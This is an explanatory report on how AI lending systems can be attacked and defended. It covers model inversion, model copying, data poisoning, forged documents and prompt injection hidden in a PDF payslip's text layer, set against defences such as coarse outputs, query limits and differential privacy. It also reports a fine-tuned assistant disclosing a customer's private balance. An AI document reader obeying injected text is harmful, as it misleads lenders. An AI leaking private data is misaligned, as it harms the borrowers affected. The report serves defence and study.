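# Attacks on AI Lending Systems: Model Inversion, Data Poisoning, Prompt Injection and Forged Documents

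## How lenders use AI and where it can be attacked

Lenders now use software to help check the facts in a loan application and judge how likely the applicant is to stop paying. A document reader, now often a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, extracts facts from payslips, bank statements and other submitted files. A credit model, which is a statistical model trained on past loans, estimates the applicant's risk of default.

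Attackers can target either system, and four kinds of attack matter most in lending. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer private facts about people whose data trained it or whom it has scored. Data poisoning adds or alters training records so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Prompt injection places text in a language model's input, for instance inside a payslip, and the model follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as data. Document forgery, the oldest of the four, means generating or altering a document to deceive, and AI tools now help forgers do this.

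### One application, from upload to decision

Suppose an applicant named Helen Marsh earns £42,000 a year and wants to borrow £210,000 to buy a flat. Her broker fills in the form and uploads her passport, payslips and three months of bank statements.

The lender first checks the applicant's identity. Software compares her passport photograph with a short video of her face and looks for signs of tampering. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, lists such remote identity checks among banks' uses of AI, along with classifying documents and scoring individuals' creditworthiness.

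The next stage is document intake, which covers every step from receiving Marsh's files to passing facts from them to the credit decision. Older document readers relied on templates. An engineer specified where payslips from a particular payroll system showed gross pay, and the software copied whatever characters it found there, so it failed when the layout changed. A language model doesn't need a template. The lender's software gives it the payslip with a standing request for the employer, pay date and gross pay, and the model returns those fields even from layouts nobody prepared it for. It can also sort files by type, or flag that the employer on the payslip does not match the salary line on the bank statement. But the model receives the request and the payslip as one stream of input, with no hard boundary between the instructions it should follow and the document it should only read.

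The lender then asks a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, for Marsh's history of debts and missed payments. She would find this information hard to falsify because she never handles it.

The credit model receives a row of numbers (income 42,000, loan 210,000, two credit cards, no missed payments), not the payslip itself. It returns a probability of default, which the lender's own rules turn into a decision. A cautious lender might refuse anyone above 4%. It might also cap every loan at four and a half times income, which would rule out Marsh's request for five times hers.

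If a more generous lender approves the loan, it records over the following years whether Marsh pays on time. It then adds her record to the data it uses to train the next version of its credit model.

### How a credit model is trained

Training starts with a table of past loans. Each row records what the lender knew on the day of the application and whether the borrower later defaulted (1) or not (0). Lenders commonly count 90 days of arrears as a default.

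The simplest credit model in wide use is logistic regression. It multiplies each input $x$ by a weight $b$, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

To train it, the lender's software searches for the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes $y$. Usually that means making the following quantity, the log loss, as small as possible over all $n$ loans:

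$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

A predicted default risk of 2% adds almost nothing to the loss if the borrower repaid, but a lot if they defaulted.

Suppose Marsh's inputs give $z = -3.9$, a default risk of about 2%, and the weight on the ratio of loan to income is 0.5. A forged payslip showing £60,000 would cut that ratio from 5 to 3.5. Her $z$ would fall to −4.65 and her estimated risk to just under 1%, and she would also come in under the cautious lender's cap. The model itself would be unaltered and its arithmetic correct, but the income it used would be false.

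Many banks now prefer models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions about their data. In the most common version, the software fits one small tree, fits a second to the first tree's errors, and continues this way for hundreds of rounds, adding up the results. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that tree-based models were the main type for credit scoring in workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks.

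With either method, every row in the table influences the finished model, which makes two of the four threats possible. The first is data poisoning, in which someone who can add or alter rows shifts the model in a direction they choose. The second is model inversion. Because a row may leave a trace in the model, someone who studies the outputs closely may be able to infer details about the person that row describes.

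Before using a model, lenders test it on loans held back from training. They often measure how well it ranks these loans by AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But if the held-back loans come from the same corrupted table as the training loans, a good AUC is weak evidence that the model is sound. The table is harder for outsiders to corrupt because refused applicants have no repayment record with the lender. To plant a row by ordinary means, an outsider must first obtain a loan and then wait for its repayment record to develop.

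The length of the wait depends on how often the lender retrains. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 300 banking executives in which only 36% of banks continuously retrained their AI models. That figure covers AI of all kinds, and two software sellers, SAS and Microsoft, commissioned the survey. None of the 13 banks in the European workshops let a model keep learning on its own after deployment. Both findings can be true because a bank can retrain often and still have staff examine each new version before it goes live. That review gives the bank a chance to catch poisoned records, which a self-updating model would learn from without anyone checking them.

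### How many lenders use these systems

Estimates of how many lenders use AI in credit models vary several-fold, mostly because surveys count different things. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that ten of the 13 participating banks used AI for credit scoring, and that these ten made up about 67% of all the large banks that reported having such a system in live use. That implies that roughly 15 of the 110 banks that supplied data for 2024, or about one in seven, scored credit with AI. The same calculation for fraud detection gives about 38 banks, or one in three.

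The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with 54% of financial firms having AI credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. This may overstate live use, because it includes pilots and the sample had 203 young technology firms but only 149 traditional institutions. The ECB's figure of one in seven may instead leave out banks that have scored borrowers with logistic regression for decades, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, it is not yet settled whether that method counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. Those models can be attacked whether or not they are classed as AI, so the ECB's figure is best taken as a low estimate of how many large euro-area banks have a credit model worth attacking.

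Language models have spread faster, but in other parts of the business. None of the 13 European banks used generative AI for credit scoring; they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. But 63% of the firms in the Cambridge survey ran internal workflows on outside companies' foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Generative AI made up 56% of all the AI systems that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

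Surveys tend to group document intake with other uses of AI, so figures for it are less certain. In the United States, Fannie Mae's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Shape Mortgage Lending?*, a 2018 survey, found that 27% of mortgage lenders had used or tried AI tools. KPMG's *2025 mortgage executive research* (2025) described most lenders and servicers as testing AI for specific tasks, including fraud detection and document management. In a 2026 survey of brokers covered by National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training*, 26% used AI products for underwriting or income verification, and 76.5% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model may therefore process a borrower's payslip before the lender receives it.

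People still make most of the larger decisions. At the banks in the ECB's workshops, AI scores supported a human decision-maker, except on small retail loans, which software often approved or refused alone. A mortgage like Marsh's would normally go to a person. Of the 105 firms that answered the British survey's detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year.

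Human oversight can be limited, however. The ECB found that banks disagreed about what a "human in the loop" does, and that at some banks the person only explained decisions to customers who asked. An underwriter who sees only the income extracted from a payslip, and not the payslip itself, will not catch a document reader's mistake. In the survey that Noto reports, 76% of banking executives thought AI would make risk decisions on its own within five years.

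### Where the four threats enter

| Threat | Point of entry | Likely attacker | What the attacker must control | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | The credit model's outputs | Outsider with query access, or an insider | Many queries, and usually some facts about the target | Leaked data |
| Data poisoning | The training table, before the next retraining | Data supplier or insider; less easily, a group of borrowers | Some of the training rows or their recorded outcomes | Wrong decisions on later applicants |
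| Prompt injection | The document reader | Applicant or broker | One file that a language model will read | Wrong decision; leaked data if the reader can reach other files |
| Forged document | The identity check and document intake | Applicant or broker | One convincing file | Wrong decision |

Applicants have the least access of anyone on this list and the most obvious motive. They control the files they submit, which is enough to forge a document or inject a prompt. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), a guide from the financial industry's body for sharing security information, defines indirect prompt injection as malicious prompts placed in third-party data that a model retrieves while working. A payslip fits that definition. An applicant who forges a salary wants it to look right to anyone who opens the file, while one who injects a prompt wants no person to notice it. A PDF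 can hide the prompt in its text layer, the stored machine-readable text that can differ from what a person sees on the page.

A dishonest broker can do anything an applicant can, and can do it repeatedly. After fifty submissions to one lender, a broker knows fairly well which files pass.

Insiders and data suppliers can reach the training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, describes three ways to poison it. To change recorded outcomes, an attacker must reach historical data or an outsourced labelling service. To change inputs such as income, the attacker needs access where someone collects or processes the data. The easiest method is to add a small number of new records while the lender keeps retraining. Credit models are somewhat better protected than this list suggests, because their labels come from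 the lender's own payment ledger rather than from hired annotators. Attackers could still get in through suppliers, however. Most banks in the ECB workshops built their credit models in-house, but often with outside data, risk engines or open-source code. In the British survey, outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material.

An outsider with query access seeks information rather than a loan, and gets it by submitting many slightly different applications and comparing the answers. A service that returns exact scores or instant quotes therefore reveals far more than a lender that sends a yes or no by post.

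Zeng and colleagues sort such attacks into seventeen subtypes by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Six occur during training and updating, all forms of poisoning. Four occur at deployment, where an attacker alters an input slightly to change the model's decision, much as an applicant might adjust figures until the score passes. The other seven, four kinds of prompt injection and three kinds of deepfake, occur in day-to-day operation. This scheme helps lenders because it links each attack to a point where someone could add a check, but it only partly covers the four threats to lending. The survey considers privacy only where it affects how attacks work or how researchers test them, so it largely leaves out model inversion. Its deepfakes are synthetic or swapped faces that defeat identity checks, not altered payslips.

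Zeng and colleagues start from the premise that financial AI runs with minimal human intervention, so that small errors pass through automatic decisions and grow. This is accurate enough for card-fraud screening or a small online loan, but the European and British figures suggest that it fits mortgages less well.

The evidence for the four threats is very uneven. Forged documents have already reached real lenders, including Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Research on prompt injection consists mostly of experiments and demonstrations, some of them by companies that sell defences. The evidence for poisoning and inversion comes largely from laboratories, where researchers often give the attacker more access than a lender would. Many defences have passed tests only on simplified benchmarks, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, and results are hard to reproduce because banks' data is private. A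 success rate from a public dataset shows that an attack can work under the conditions the researchers chose, but does not estimate how often lenders suffer such attacks.

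## Recovering borrowers' data from a credit model

Someone who can query a credit model can try three attacks on it. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to work out a missing entry, such as a past default. In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and tries to find out whether the lender trained the model on it. Both recover facts about people and so are forms of model inversion, though many papers use that name only for attribute inference. In model extraction, the attacker targets the model itself, sending it many queries and building a working copy from the answers.

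### Inferring a hidden fact from a score

Suppose a landlord wants to know whether a prospective tenant has ever defaulted on a loan. He knows her income, job and current debts, and he has seen the default risk that a lender's model gave her. Call the hidden fact $x$, the known facts $k$ and the model's output $y$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

$$P(x \mid y,k) = \frac{P(x \mid k)\,P(y \mid x,k)}{P(y \mid k)}$$

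The denominator is the same whether or not she defaulted, so he can drop it when he compares the two possibilities:

$$P(x \mid y,k) \propto P(x \mid k)\cdot P(y \mid x,k)$$

The factor $P(x \mid k)$ is the probability the attacker would give $x$ without the model. If one in ten people with the borrower's income, job and debts has defaulted before, he would put the probability that she has defaulted at 10%. The factor $P(y \mid x,k)$ is the probability of the model's output if $x$ were true. In this example, the model returns a risk of 0.30 for someone with her known facts and a past default, and 0.12 for someone with the same facts and no past default. If her score is 0.30, the probability of that output is 1 with a past default and 0 without one, so the attacker's probability that she has defaulted rises from 10% to 100%.

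Suppose the lender tells her only that she passed a cutoff of 0.35. She would have passed with or without a clean record, so both likelihoods are 1 and his estimate stays at 10%. This protection depends on the cutoff. If it were 0.20, an approval would prove that her record is clean as surely as the exact score does.

The landlord would rarely know everything else about her. If he doesn't know how many credit cards she has, she could have a range of scores whether or not she has defaulted before. Suppose a score near 0.30 occurs for 60% of borrowers like her who have defaulted and 10% of those who haven't. Starting from a 10% chance that she has defaulted, he compares 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, which raises his estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40%. He also needs her actual score, which lenders seldom disclose. Where a lender charges riskier borrowers more, he can use her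 personalised interest rate instead.

In most published experiments, the attacker has a weaker clue than this. He knows whether the borrower defaulted, as recorded in the training table, but not the score. If the landlord knows only that the tenant defaulted on this loan, the likelihoods are the model's own estimates, 0.30 with an earlier default and 0.12 without one. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 and 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.108, so his belief in an earlier default rises from 10% to only 22%.

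Matt Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the attack in 2014, against a model that suggested doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They started with a patient's dose, demographic details and medical history, tried each possible value of a genetic marker, and kept the most probable one. They guessed the marker almost as accurately as a linear model trained for that purpose on the original data.

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) reports weaker results for the method on decision trees that users of BigML, an online machine learning service, had published. One tree came from a survey on how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. When the attack could only query the tree, 86% of its "yes" guesses were right, but it found only 21% of the people who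 had answered yes. On a larger survey that asked about pornographic films, 39% of the "yes" guesses were right, and the attack found 1% of the people who had answered yes.

They then used the full trees, which BigML let anyone download with a count of the training records on each path. Every "yes" guess was now correct in both surveys. In the larger survey, the attack still missed nearly everyone whose true answer was "yes", and its overall accuracy (80.3%) was below that of always answering "no" (82.0%). Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the harm, because an attacker could be sure of the answers of the few people the attack did pick out. A lender that shares a tree-based model with a partner can remove the training-record counts with little downside.

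### Whether the model beats ordinary guessing

The landlord's 22% came from two default rates, 0.30 and 0.12. Anyone with good statistics on borrowers could have found similar rates without using the lender's model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) raised this objection to much of the earlier research. They asked whether the attacks achieved anything more than imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from similar records.

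The researchers trained each neural network on 50,000 hospital or census records. Three attackers then each looked at 10,000 people in the training data and picked the 100 they thought most likely to have a particular trait. In the hospital data, the trait was Hispanic ethnicity, which 28% of patients had. One attacker had only some outside records from the same population. A second could also query the model, and a third could inspect the activity of the model's individual neurons. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were right.

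| Outside records held | No access to the model | With queries | With the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 outside records, access to the model did not improve their guesses. Querying the model without imputation did no better than picking at random. Only an attacker who could see inside the model gained much, and only when outside records were scarce. For a lender, that attacker would be an employee, a supplier or someone who had stolen the model file.

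Jayaraman and Evans concluded that the models mostly leaked facts about the population, not about individuals in the training table. A tenant who had never borrowed from the lender would be about as exposed as one who had. They still considered this a privacy risk when the attacker could not have learned the population's statistics otherwise.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, replied that real attackers rarely have such well-matched outside data. In one test on census records, 52% of the people in the training data had the hidden attribute. When only 10% or 20% of the attacker's outside records had it, imputation did worse than attacks that queried the model, no matter how many records the attacker had.

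Their other argument was that averages hide the people most at risk. An attacker can change only the hidden attribute in a query and watch how far the model's confidence moves. A large movement in one group, say one occupation, suggests that the model relies heavily on the attribute for that group and that guesses about its members will be good. On the census data, accuracy rose from 70% for everyone to 82% for the most exposed tenth by occupation, and to 87% when the attacker also used type of employer, race and sex to choose whom to target. Imputation from mismatched data managed 65% and 69% on the corresponding targets. With perfectly matched data it managed 82% and 78%, so even an ideal guesser lost to the most finely targeted attack. (Some of their larger effects came from datasets in which they had set the correlations group by group, which makes the census result the better guide.)

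Both papers can be right, because they make different assumptions about what the attacker already knows. A rival bank or credit bureau has excellent statistics on borrowers and would learn little from querying another lender's model, while a landlord or fraudster has poor statistics and might learn something. Neither paper tested the case in which the attacker sees the target's exact score. Bayes' rule gives near-certainty in that case, which is also the easiest for a lender to prevent.

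### Finding out who was in the training data

Knowing that someone's record is in a model's training data can reveal sensitive information about them. If a lender specialises in consolidating problem debts, anyone who can prove that a person's record is in its training data has also proved that the person borrowed from it.

The attack works because models usually fit the records they learned from a little better than new ones. To exploit the difference, an attacker builds many stand-in models, half of them with the target's record and half without, and notes how confident each is about that record. This gives two distributions, IN and OUT. The attacker then queries the real model, obtains a signal $s$ such as its confidence, and computes

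$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{IN}}(s)}{p_{\text{OUT}}(s)}$$

A high score means that the real model behaves like the stand-ins that had the record.

In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) ran this attack on a tabular foundation model, a general-purpose model for tables. A lender would give such a model a set of past loans with each new application, and the model would predict from those examples without any training by the lender. The private records are therefore part of the input every time the model runs. The researchers used five public datasets, including German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows average results for four kinds of attacker. Its last column gives the share of members found when the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members, so guessing would score 1%.

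| What the attacker can do | AUC | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| See decisions only | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| See probabilities | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| See decisions and add records | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| See probabilities and add records | 0.96 | 75.4% |

On German Credit alone, the attacker who saw probabilities found 10.9% of members, about eleven times better than chance. This would still be of limited use against a real lender. If an attacker tested 1,000 people, ten of whom were in the lender's table, the attack would flag about one real member and ten others at these rates, and the attacker could not tell them apart. The high figures in the bottom rows depend on adding records to the lender's data, a form of data poisoning that is much harder than asking for quotes.

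Some individuals are far more exposed than average. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) measured the risk for each record and found that attack accuracy approached 100% for the most vulnerable records under two recent models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2. The published breakdown is for maternal health data, but unusual borrowers, such as the only applicant with a very high income and three defaults, would plausibly also be more exposed in a loan dataset.

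Lenders can also leak data by sharing synthetic data, meaning artificial records from a model that has learned the patterns in the real ones. A bank may give such records to an outside firm that it wants to build or test a model. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest held in 2024 and 2025 that tested how well synthetic data hides the originals. The organisers trained generators called diffusion models, each on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. For each generator, they gave contestants a list of real transactions and asked which half it had been trained on. Contestants could practise on 30 other generators of each type with the answers supplied. The score was the share of training transactions they identified while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, so guessing would score 10%.

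The contest drew 71 participants and more than 700 entries. The best team found 46% of members when it could inspect the generator and 25% when it had only the synthetic records. In the second case, it also wrongly flagged 10% of non-members. Since members made up half of the lists, about 71% of the transactions it flagged had been in the training data. When the generators also learned from the bank's linked tables, the winning scores fell to 35% and 23%. The organisers had expected the extra information to help attackers, if anything, and have no firm explanation for the drop.

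*MIA-EPT* (2025) describes a runner-up's attack that uses only synthetic records. The attacker trains small models on the synthetic table to predict each column from the others, then applies them to a real record. The pattern of errors differs between records the generator was trained on and those it wasn't, and the attacker trains another model to distinguish the two. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) describes the overall winners' approach. They found that attacks designed for image generators failed on tables, and they trained a model to combine the generator's errors across many amounts and samples of random noise.

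An attacker without practice material would find it harder to choose a method. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward and Wang, 2025) compared many attacks across many kinds of generator and data and found that none was always best, though combinations were more dependable. The MIDST figures also concern single transactions, and proving that one payment was in a table is less damaging than proving that a person was. Even so, a lender should not treat a synthetic table as anonymous merely because none of its rows are real.

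Language models can memorise tables too. *Tab-MIA* (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on tabular data, and some membership attacks exceeded an AUC of 0.95 after very little of this training. Writing each row in a wordier format such as HTML or JSON made the attacks less successful. Credit models are seldom language models, so this risk is greater for a chatbot or document reader that a lender has fine-tuned on customer files.

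Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to disclose private data in its prompt. In a test scenario in *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a fictional bank manager asks an assistant to use the manager's personal notes to send his son insights on saving. The original GPT-4o noted that a customer's balance of more than $500,000 should stay private, but a version that researchers had fine-tuned to be empathetic chose to include it. Defences against membership inference would not have helped, because the balance was in the notes and not in the training data.

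### Copying the model

A logistic regression is easy to copy because its exact output can be turned back into a simple sum. If the model returns a default risk $p$, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Helen Marsh applied for a loan of five times her income, and the model gave a risk of 1.98%, which is −3.9 in log-odds. If she asks for six times her income and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 3.23%, or −3.4 in log-odds. The difference, 0.5, is the weight on the loan-to-income ratio. A model with $k$ inputs has $k+1$ unknown weights, including the intercept, so an attacker can recover a 20-input model with 21 well-chosen queries.

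A decision tree has no such equation, but it gives everyone who ends at the same point, or leaf, the same score. An attacker can identify each leaf by its distinct score, then vary one input at a time to find where the score changes. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method on a tree trained on German Credit and hosted on BigML, recovering all its paths with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. On Amazon's service, they copied a logistic regression trained on census data with 1,485 queries for 15 cents. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

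A working credit model would be harder to copy. These services let the researchers set every input freely, and BigML also accepted queries with some inputs left blank. Without blank inputs, copying the tree took 1,722 queries. A lender gets much of its data from a credit bureau, so an outsider can vary the loan amount but not the number of missed payments. The tree also had only 26 leaves, whereas many banks use models that add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such models would be harder to copy but did not test this.

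A copy of the model matters for privacy because its owner can query it without limit and without the lender noticing. The landlord could use one to find the values 0.30 and 0.12 that he needs for comparison. A fraudster could use one to adjust an application until it passes.

### Evidence from working lenders

None of this research documents an attack on a working lender. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models that they had set up in their own accounts. The MIDST transactions came from a real bank, but the contest organisers built the generators. The other experiments used public datasets, many of which cover patients or census respondents rather than borrowers.

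The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because these attacks are hard to notice. A person collecting quotes to copy a model looks much like a customer shopping around, and inferring a borrower's data causes no financial loss to investigate. But anyone who wants that data has simpler options, such as bribing an employee or stealing the database, which yield complete records instead of probabilities.

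### Coarser outputs and query limits

A lender's cheapest defence is to return less. Most applicants need a decision and a price, not a default risk to several decimal places.

Rounding the scores gives limited protection. If Marsh's lender rounded to whole percentages, an attacker would see 2% and 3% instead of 1.98% and 3.23%, and would estimate the weight as 0.42 instead of 0.50. The attacker could reduce that error by making larger changes to the inputs and more queries. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect one family of regression models. Rounding to two or three places weakened their attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only the model's decisions. Rounding protected most of the decision trees better, because it gives different leaves the same score, and the attacker relies on distinct scores to tell leaves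 apart. Fredrikson and colleagues also found that rounding sharply weakened their inversion attacks, although they did not test whether an attacker could adapt.

Returning only a decision is a stronger defence. It reduced the share of members that Wahdany and colleagues' passive attacker found from 9.9% to 1.4%, barely above chance. An attacker can still copy the model, but it takes longer. For simple two-outcome models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to build a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time. They did this by repeatedly asking about the cases their current copy was least sure of. They did not try to copy decision trees from decisions alone.

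Query limits therefore work best in combination with coarse outputs. A cap of 50 quotes per customer does not protect a 20-input regression that returns exact scores, because an attacker needs only 21 queries. If the same model returns only approvals and refusals, the attacker must spread several hundred applications over many identities, and identity checks make that harder. Brokers are harder to limit because they may have a legitimate reason to submit hundreds of applications, but a lender could look for runs of nearly identical applications that differ in one figure.

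Neither measure protects borrowers' records from an employee or supplier who has the model file, or from a partner who has received synthetic data. To guard against them, the lender has to change how it trains the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a training process produces. *FSL-BDP* (2026), which applies it to credit risk models that several institutions train together, uses the standard definition. A randomised training process $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible results,

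$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The term $\delta$ allows for a tiny probability that the main guarantee fails, and Wahdany and colleagues set $\delta$ at one in 100,000.

Take $\delta$ as zero, and let $D$ be the loan table with Marsh's record and $D'$ the same table without it. An attacker who sees the finished model can ask how much more probable it is under one table than the other. The definition caps that ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$. In its odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the attacker's prior odds by the ratio:

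$$\frac{P(\text{in}\mid \text{model})}{P(\text{out}\mid \text{model})} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{P(\text{in})}{P(\text{out})}$$

If the attacker starts out 50% certain, the prior odds are 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the final odds are at most $e \approx 2.72$, so the attacker's certainty is at most $2.72/3.72$, or 73%. This limit holds for any attack, including future ones, even if the attacker has the model file and every other row of the table.

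| ε | Largest ratio, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Certainty from a 50% prior | Certainty from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. Researchers still test values that high, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) goes up to 20, partly because the added noise can defeat practical attacks that the guarantee doesn't rule out. In Wahdany and colleagues' test on German Credit, the membership attack fell to near chance at both $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10$. A lender that relies on $\varepsilon = 10$ is assuming that future attacks won't be much better than that one.

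The definition also protects only one record, and a person may have several. If Marsh has three loans in the table, the inequality applies three times and the cap on the ratio becomes $e^{3\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who starts at 50% could then reach 95%. A lender should therefore count all of a borrower's rows as one record when it sets the privacy level.

For models that learn in small steps, the usual defense is to limit how far each record can move the weights at each step and then add random noise. Wahdany and colleagues instead divided the real records among many copies of their foundation model and had the copies vote on labels for invented applicants. They added noise to the votes, then gave the final model the invented applicants and the winning labels in place of the real records.

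The noise reduces accuracy, and the loss is large on small datasets. Wahdany and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on each outcome. Guessing between two outcomes scores 50%. Across their five datasets, the model scored 76.7% without privacy, 71.2% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 55.6% at $\varepsilon = 1$. A neural network trained with the usual noisy method scored about 52% at either level, which is close to useless. German Credit was one of the five datasets, and the largest of the others had 5,404 records.

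Noise does less harm in larger tables because each borrower is a smaller part of the total and takes less noise to hide. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) trained private models on a bank's marketing data. Accuracy was 83% at both $\varepsilon = 15$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ when the limit on each record's influence was well chosen, but fell from 82% to 74% when the limit was poorly chosen. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) found only a small loss at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $1$ on a census dataset of nearly 50,000 people, and reports a similar pattern on credit card data. But it added privacy only to a later step that evens out approval rates between groups, not to the training of the whole model.

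A bank with hundreds of thousands of loans could therefore probably use an $\varepsilon$ near 1 without losing too much accuracy, while a small lender with a few thousand could not. None of these results comes from a full-sized loan portfolio, and even a one-point drop in accuracy can cause a lender real losses on bad loans.

Differential privacy also gives little protection against two of the three attacks. Jayaraman and Evans found that it did not stop attribute inference, because their attacks relied on patterns across the population, which a useful credit model has to learn. It does not prevent copying either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training process that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model is perfectly private, because no borrower's data can affect it, but anyone can copy it immediately.

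### Giving reasons without giving away the model

The advice to return as little as possible conflicts with laws that require lenders to disclose more than the decision itself. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

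How much a reason for refusal reveals about the model depends on its form. Suppose the cautious lender refuses Marsh's request for £210,000 and tells her that it would have approved £189,000. Her income is £42,000, so dividing the approved amount by her income gives the lender's cap of 4.5 times income. A reason that states what would have to change is called a counterfactual explanation. This is the most useful kind both for an applicant, who learns exactly what to do next, and for someone copying the model, who learns a point where the decision flips without the many queries otherwise needed to find it.

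If the model is a decision tree, the attacker can use each counterfactual to divide the range of possible applications, then query each side again until no further division is possible. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) introduced this attack and tested it on datasets that included German Credit and about 30,000 credit card customers. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, it recovers trees exactly and often needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method. It also produces exact copies of random forests, which combine many trees, so combining trees does not prevent copying when the lender provides counterfactuals.

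Other explanations show how strongly each input pushed the score up or down. When an explanation gives this as a precise slope, it can directly reveal a linear model's weights. *Cutpurse* (2026) credits earlier researchers with showing that such explanations are enough to rebuild linear models exactly. For complicated models, slopes reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by less, but the reduction is still large. In one experiment on image classifiers covered by the *SoK* survey, slopes cut the queries needed for a copy with about 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million.

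Researchers typically give the attacker an exact counterfactual or slope for every query, but the law requires less of lenders. A refusal letter can name the main reasons in words, such as "income too low for the amount requested". This lets an applicant see what to change and an attacker infer the direction of one weight, but not its size or the position of the cutoff. The drawback is that honest applicants have to guess how much smaller a loan to ask for.

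A lender can also choose which true reasons to give a refused applicant, who often fails on several grounds. Some explanations apply to far more of the model's decisions than others, and so reveal more about it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) presents a method that selects explanations that always match the model's decision but reveal little about the rest of the model. On German Credit and on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, attackers generally needed more queries to copy the model equally well than with the alternatives tested, even after 2,000 answers. One alternative, a popular method called LIME, approximates the model near each applicant and can give reasons that contradict what the model did. A lender that used LIME to hide its model would risk giving applicants false reasons, despite its duty to inform them.

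Lenders can also control who receives detailed answers. They must give reasons when they turn someone down, but an anonymous quote tool doesn't have to show the largest loan that would be approved. If lenders give such answers only to people who have proved their identity and completed an application, a fraudster must use a different identity for each one, and a method that needs hundreds of counterfactuals becomes slow and conspicuous.

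## Corrupting the data a credit model learns from

Suppose 200 of a lender's past borrowers were couriers and 40 of them defaulted. The lender's model estimates a courier's risk of default at 20%, and the lender refuses anyone above 18%. Someone then adds 50 fake records of couriers who repaid to the training table. The table now shows 40 defaults among 250 couriers, or 16%, so the lender will stop refusing couriers once it retrains the model.

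The attacker did not need all fifty. If a group has $n$ borrowers and $d$ defaults, and the cutoff is $c$, the number of fabricated repaid loans $m$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{d}{n+m} < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m > \frac{d}{c} - n$$

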